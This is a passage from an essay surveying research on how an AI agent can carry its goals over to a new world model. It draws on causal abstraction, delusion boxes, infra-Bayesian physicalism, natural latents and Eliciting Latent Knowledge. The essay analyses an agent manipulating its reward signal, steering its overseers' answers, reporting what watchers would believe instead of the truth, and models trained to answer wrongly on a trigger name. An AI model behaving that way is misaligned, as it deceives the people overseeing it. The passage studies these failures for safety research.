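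The result depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm passes the test on every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity produces each possible output.
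- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each input produces a different pattern of activity in a layer, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can send each altered state to a pattern that produces the required output.

They also trained such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer of a small network than in the first. With flexible non-linear maps, this difference disappeared. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

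In another experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the two larger of the four models learned to do this, but Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm for the task with all four. The match was perfect for models of every size before any training. This goes beyond their theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

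Such a map can be hard to learn. One algorithm for the matching task stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map tested, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of its non-linear maps. A map for the sentence task had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data. The paper describes its theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, and says the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data.

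The test fixes the network's inputs and outputs in advance, much as de Blanc fixes the agent's actions and sensors. This doesn't prevent the trivial matches, because the alignment map also determines what counts as changing a variable inside the network. A map between the two models of the heated room has no such freedom, because *heat* and *wait* already apply to every state of both models and the map has to match their effects in every state.

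Allowing only linear maps doesn't eliminate spurious matches, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found. In one language model, a linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the man" took "is" and "the woman" took "are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't normally follow one. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity, one that separates men from women and one that makes plural verbs more likely.

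Such errors can also look plausible. In a model that adds two-digit numbers, another linear map appeared to locate the step of carrying a one. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition doesn't seem to depend on them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the detailed model each high-level variable is represented.

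Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but few of these matches explain anything. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning. If a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces match in the same way, and we think she uses a general method, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too.

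Testing generalisation would reject the map that failed on unseen names, but it doesn't help in the lamp example, where all four maps predict equally well. Geiger and colleagues also say that good explanations suit the goals and interests of the people who use them. That is reasonable for explanation, but an agent that has lost its utility can't use its goals to decide which match is good.

### The case for accepting the merger

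Perhaps refinement is right to merge *kept* with *broken*. If two states never differ in their effects on anyone, it is hard to say why the difference between them matters. The woman could be mistaken about whether she kept her promise, and nothing would ever correct her or make the mistake matter. Our attachment to promises and originals may come from ordinary cases, in which broken promises hurt people and forgeries are discovered. On this view, we extend the attachment to imaginary cases where the reason for it is absent.

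Giving up a value in this way has precedents. Someone might once have wanted to be at absolute rest, but according to modern physics no such state exists, since the uniform motion of everything together would make no difference to anything. The sensible response is to drop the goal, because it never referred to a real state. An agent that wants to reach cell 3 of a featureless ring may be in the same position.

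Functionalism gives this reply a theoretical basis. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, two states with exactly the same role are the same mental state, and merging them loses nothing. A functionalist would likewise say that nothing mental is lost if someone replaces a person's brain, part by part, with components that work identically.

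This position is coherent, but it has uncomfortable consequences. An agent that merges *original* with *copy* will exchange one for the other for even the smallest gain, and if people are also interchangeable with perfect copies, it will do the same with people. The position also makes the importance of a promise depend on whether keeping or breaking it leaves traces. If a hidden camera was running at the grave, the difference between *kept* and *broken* may matter because they have different futures, but it can't matter if the camera's battery was flat. Many consequentialists would accept this, since they judge acts by their effects, but people who think the woman owed something to her friend will feel that the camera is irrelevant.

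Functionalists also have to say whose behaviour counts. If only the agent's sensors count, the duck whose illness the camera never reveals is again merged with a healthy duck. Most functionalists would reject this because the two ducks' nervous systems are in different states with different roles. But to describe those roles, they have to label what counts as injuring the duck and what counts as avoiding injury. Without any labels, the coarsest equivalence merges all states, including pain and pleasure. Functionalism therefore still needs someone to supply the first distinctions for every creature whose states matter.

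Accepting every merger that functionalists recommend would still not solve translation. Suppose the agent has separate sensors for the lamp and the indicator. All four states are then functionally different, so a functionalist would keep them all, but the agent still doesn't know the utility of (on, off).

Arbital gives two examples in which all the relevant facts are available. After the diamond-making agent discovers neutrons, it knows that carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. It has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. People face a similar question about chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same parts as ours, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language. If we redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, we would implicitly be deciding whether a chimpanzee is one. Two people could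 agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and behaviour and still disagree about how much its life should count.

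## What additional information could settle the translation?

In the basic lamp example, two value judgements are enough to settle the translation. If someone who understands the new model says whether (on, on) and (on, off) are each good or bad, only one of the four maps fits her answers. The agent can then work out the utilities of the states she didn't judge.

To separate the lamp from the indicator, though, she has to judge states where the two maps disagree. Judging (on, on) and (off, off) isn't enough, because both maps label the first as lit and the second as unlit. If she calls both of those states good, perhaps because she likes the two lights to match, no map fits, and the agent learns that her values aren't a translation of its old utility.

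A yes-or-no judgement can at best halve the number of maps, so the number of judgements needed depends on how many maps the dynamics leave. When the new model also records the colour of the wall, there are 2²⁰ maps, and each judgement settles only one of the twenty pairs of states that *flip* exchanges, so she would have to judge twenty of the forty states. If the agent could assume that the colour is irrelevant, as it might if it preferred natural properties in Lewis's sense, two judgements would again be enough.

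### Who can judge the new states?

The person has to understand the new model before she can judge its states. If its states are labeled 1 to 4, she can't answer a question about state 3 until she knows what it represents.

The agent could bring about state 3 and let her look, but then she judges only what she sees. If she can see the indicator but not the lamp, she will give (on, off) the same judgement as (off, off). There are also states nobody should create just to ask about them, such as a house on fire.

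Understanding a state may not be enough to judge it either. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that the usual examples have fairly obvious resolutions, and describes a scenario that its writer would not know how to resolve.

An Arbital article describes an agent that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret its goals. The agent would first have to find the programmers in its new model. If it had learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms and its new model contained only quantum fields, it would face the same translation problem again. A commenter disagrees, and argues that an agent would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions and could use the same method again under the new physics. That seems right for an agent that learned the concept from experience, but it would not help one whose designers wrote "programmer" directly into the old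 model.

The agent doesn't need to ask about every ambiguity. In (on, on), *stay* is the best action under both the lamp map and the indicator map, so the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. In (on, off), the best action depends on which map is right, and Arbital advises asking in such cases instead of maximising an average over the possible matches.

The agent must also not try to influence the answer. In (on, off), with γ = 0.9, the agent expects a total of 10 if the lamp matters and 9 if the indicator does. If it cared only about a high total under whichever utility it ended up with, it would prefer to hear "the lamp". One of Arbital's proposed research problems is therefore to design an agent that treats the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past, which its actions can't change.

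De Blanc suggests using a single model with utilities for only some of its states, which fits the same pattern. This would remove the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. The states with utilities could be the old ones, or new ones that a person has inspected.

The translation then depends on the rule for generalising. Suppose the agent knows that (on, on) is worth 1 and (off, off) is worth 0. It might prefer utilities that change little between states one action apart. But no action leads from these two states to (on, off) or (off, on), so this preference doesn't constrain the utilities of those states.

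### Percepts

Another way to avoid translation is to define the utility on something that both models contain. AIXI defines it on percepts, which leaves it open to de Blanc's objection about manipulated reward signals. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds. The agent could build a device that takes control of the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds.

Ring and Orseau's argument, as Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, presents it, shows when such an agent would choose to deceive itself. They imagine a delusion box that lets the agent set its own observations. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability p, the highest possible reward is 1, and it expects an average reward of r without the box. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore prefers the box whenever

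p > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.8, the agent needs to be only 83% sure that the box exists. If the box is really there, the agent can become almost certain of it by exploring.

### Descriptions that the agent matches to its model

Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. The designer doesn't know in advance which variables the model will contain, so she defines utility in terms of a description, and the agent looks for something in the model that fits the description.

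In his first example, the environment has three hidden bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, v takes the previous value of r, and s becomes 1 if the previous r and v differed and 0 otherwise, except that s takes the opposite value with probability 0.01. The agent's sensors show s and v. The agent's utility is 1 if it sets a certain output equal to "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has learned the model, it finds that r is the only variable that fits this description.

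The agent can also set its own sensor readings, but it has no reason to. While it observes s, it can predict the next value of r with certainty. If it misses one observation, its prediction is right with probability 0.99, and that probability falls the longer it goes without observing. Hibbard notes that this motive to keep observing depends on the environment's randomness. In a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict r forever without observing s again.

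With this approach, the agent applies the original description again whenever its model changes, instead of translating from the previous model, so mistakes in one translation don't carry over into the next. But Hibbard assumes that the agent has an algorithm for matching descriptions to models, and he acknowledges that a description may fit nothing or several things. In the lamp example, "the bit that *flip* changes" fits both the lamp and the indicator. "The bit in the ceiling" would fit only the lamp, but the agent would have to recognise a ceiling in its new model.

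Arbital's diamond maximiser shows how hard the matching can be. The task is to design an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, with unlimited computing power so that no other difficulty interferes. If the agent works like AIXI, it considers every program that could predict its observations. Such a program might contain a detailed simulation of atoms, but it could represent them in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

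One remedy is to restrict the agent to models written in a language people can read, such as networks of causes and effects. The designer could then describe carbon by its structure, as six particles of one kind near six of a second and six of a third, without knowing the model's name for it. This description would also exclude carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, even if no one had considered that case.

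If the designer instead defined diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, she would have to specify which cause she meant, because the camera and the light in the room also help to cause such pictures. Even a readable language may not be enough, because the simplest model in that language could simulate some other program that nobody can read.

One commenter on the article argues that the whole difficulty comes from the example. Diamond is so easy to define that designers are tempted to write the definition directly into a model, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real values. He still accepts that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem.

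### Computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define utility on computations. Models may disagree about what the universe is made of, but the possible computer programs are the same in all of them. An agent of this kind cares about which programs the universe runs and what they output. (Infra-Bayesian agents reason with sets of probability distributions, so that they can be uncertain without assigning one definite probability.)

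Applying this requires a test for whether the universe runs a program. Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform, which is based on whether the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. If the output is 0, a needle points left with probability 0.9, and if it is 1, the needle points left with probability 0.2. The two distributions over the needle's position overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

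This kind of diamond maximiser would start from a theory of physics in which diamond is defined, such as classical physics. A history in that theory counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. If the agent later adopts a quantum model, it checks whether the quantum world carries out those classical computations. The designer has to choose the theory, and Kosoy and Appel say no choice is uniquely right. Definitions of diamond that are equivalent in our universe may not be in others.

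They also considered a map like φ, from physical states to the model on which the agent's values are defined. They rejected it partly because an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would then take some strange ones too seriously. Once a hypothesis includes a rule for identifying paperclips, adding that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex.

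In reply to a reader, Kosoy says the framework solves the ontology problem by treating computations as the correct ontology. This makes values comparable across models, but it doesn't obviously help with the lamp. If "lit" is a bit that *flip* reverses in some program, the lamp and the indicator both seem to run that program. In Kosoy and Appel's utility functions, the best history that the universe runs determines how well the agent is doing. An agent in (on, off) might therefore count itself as having a lit lamp whichever bit mattered.

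The framework also requires that running more computations never makes things worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad overall. But most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is flawed, and that we should accept the consequence. About a year later, Kosoy still called this the strongest objection and knew of no solution that didn't require accepting something strange.

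### Concepts that any good model must contain

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, and ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. If Alice has the old model and Bob the new one, this function maps from the new model to the old one, as φ does.

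The two agents must give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's latent variable must also make X₁ and X₂ independent once its value is known, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. A latent variable is natural if it meets this condition and a second one, redundancy, which requires that either part alone be enough to work out its value.

Suppose two cameras photograph the lamp at the same moment, and each picture may also show a speck of dust from its own lens. Whether the lamp is on is a natural latent, because either picture shows it and, once we know it, one picture gives no further information about the other. Bob might use a more detailed latent variable that also records whether the first lens is dusty. We can still read the state of the lamp from it. But if Alice used the more detailed variable and Bob the simpler one, she could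 not tell from his whether the lens was dusty.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent variable is natural. In the exact case the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals f₁(X₁) and also f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix a value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too.
3. These are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore determines the value of Alice's.
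4. Conversely, Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂. Alice's variable must be a function of each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

Few real concepts meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so it also has an approximate version. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

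Another of their examples is encouraging for de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and distant regions are roughly independent once the temperature is known, so temperature is approximately a natural latent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two such regions and explains what connects them, it must contain enough information to recover the temperature.

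Natural latents don't always exist. If the second camera shows the lamp in the wrong state 10% of the time, and the lamp is on half the time, a single picture from that camera leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. Using many pictures from each camera would reduce that uncertainty, provided their errors were independent.

The theorem is less helpful with the lamp and the indicator. Suppose both cameras can see both lights, and both models predict that the lights always match. Then "the lamp is on" and "the indicator is on" are the same variable with probability 1, and it translates. But two of the four maps disagree only about states where the lights don't match, which have probability 0. If the new model gives those states a substantial probability, the two models no longer agree about the pictures, so the theorem doesn't apply. If both models allow for mismatches, the lamp and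 the indicator each translate correctly because every picture shows both, but then the old model already distinguished them.

The larger open assumption is that the things people value are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss human values, but they give some reasons to expect shared concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. Health and warmth may well be natural latents, since they affect many parts of the world at once. A kept promise that left no trace can't be one, because there is no evidence to infer it from.

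Even if every valued thing were a natural latent, many things that nobody values would be natural latents too. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

### Learning a translator from examples

One could also train a translator on cases where people know the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has a detailed model of the vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second system, the reporter, reads the first system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

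Two different reporters could do well in training. A direct translator puts the first system's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the cameras, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

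In the lamp example, suppose a person cares about the lamp but can see only the indicator. She labels (on, on) as lit and (off, off) as unlit, because the lights have always matched. Both the lamp map (the direct translator) and the indicator map (the human simulator) fit her labels. More labels of the same kind won't distinguish the two maps, and if she labels (on, off) by what she can see, her mistaken label will fit only the indicator map.

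A preference for simple reporters may not help either. The direct translator may have to become more complicated as the AI's model does, while a person's way of interpreting the pictures stays the same. Christiano and his co-authors considered many training methods and described a possible failure for each.

Later experiments have had mixed results. One method looks inside a language model for a feature that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet this requirement, much as the lamp and the indicator both respond correctly to *flip*. Mallen and colleagues (2023) were more successful with models they had trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity for questions without the name could often recover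 the right answers to questions with it. But the researchers had created the errors themselves, so they knew which questions to keep for the test.

### How people manage

De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai (2012) thinks that people mostly avoid reinterpreting them. He imagines a robot that collects spare change and whose utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input. A prankster replaces the robot's world model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because the new model contains no coins for the function to evaluate.

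People keep functioning after they learn physics. According to Dai, they keep a model made of themselves, other people and inert matter, and leave their values unchanged. They add rules for using physics in limited circumstances to improve their predictions. In a person's everyday model, pain is a property of whoever is suffering, so a doctor can use neuroscience to treat it without deciding which movements of particles are pain.

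Arbital describes the same arrangement as a multi-level map. An engineer thinks about wings when she designs an aeroplane and about atoms when she chooses an alloy. When the article appeared, there was no formal theory of reasoning with such maps. The article also warns that the problem could arise long before an agent discovers any new physics, if the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

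Dai doubts that the human method will work if minds become very unlike ours. People might make vast numbers of copies of themselves or merge into groups with no clear boundaries, and then it would be unclear who counts as "other people". One commenter mentions somebody who wants to weigh everyone's views equally and has to decide what to do about minds uploaded to computers.

He also doesn't think past changes of belief are much of a guide. Losing faith in God is a common example of an ontological crisis, but he points out that a model without gods is just the old model with the number of gods set to zero. The believer's other categories survive, whereas none of them exist in particle physics.

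Another commenter proposes a general solution that combines two steps. A person forms her everyday model of the world through her senses and reasoning, and she then judges that model by her values. Together, the steps give a judgement of the world itself. This is U∘φ again, where φ sends each state of the world to what the person would believe about it. It fails in the same way as the human simulator, because someone who sees only the indicator would judge (off, on) to be lit.

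Dai also thinks human values may have no acceptable translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled method, and evolution put our everyday model together so haphazardly that there may not be one. A commenter replies that the problem is too many solutions, since many utilities on the new model would make the robot collect coins in its old surroundings. The lamp example supports the commenter, but Dai's worry about arbitrariness remains, because an agent with four acceptable maps and no reason to prefer one can only choose arbitrarily.
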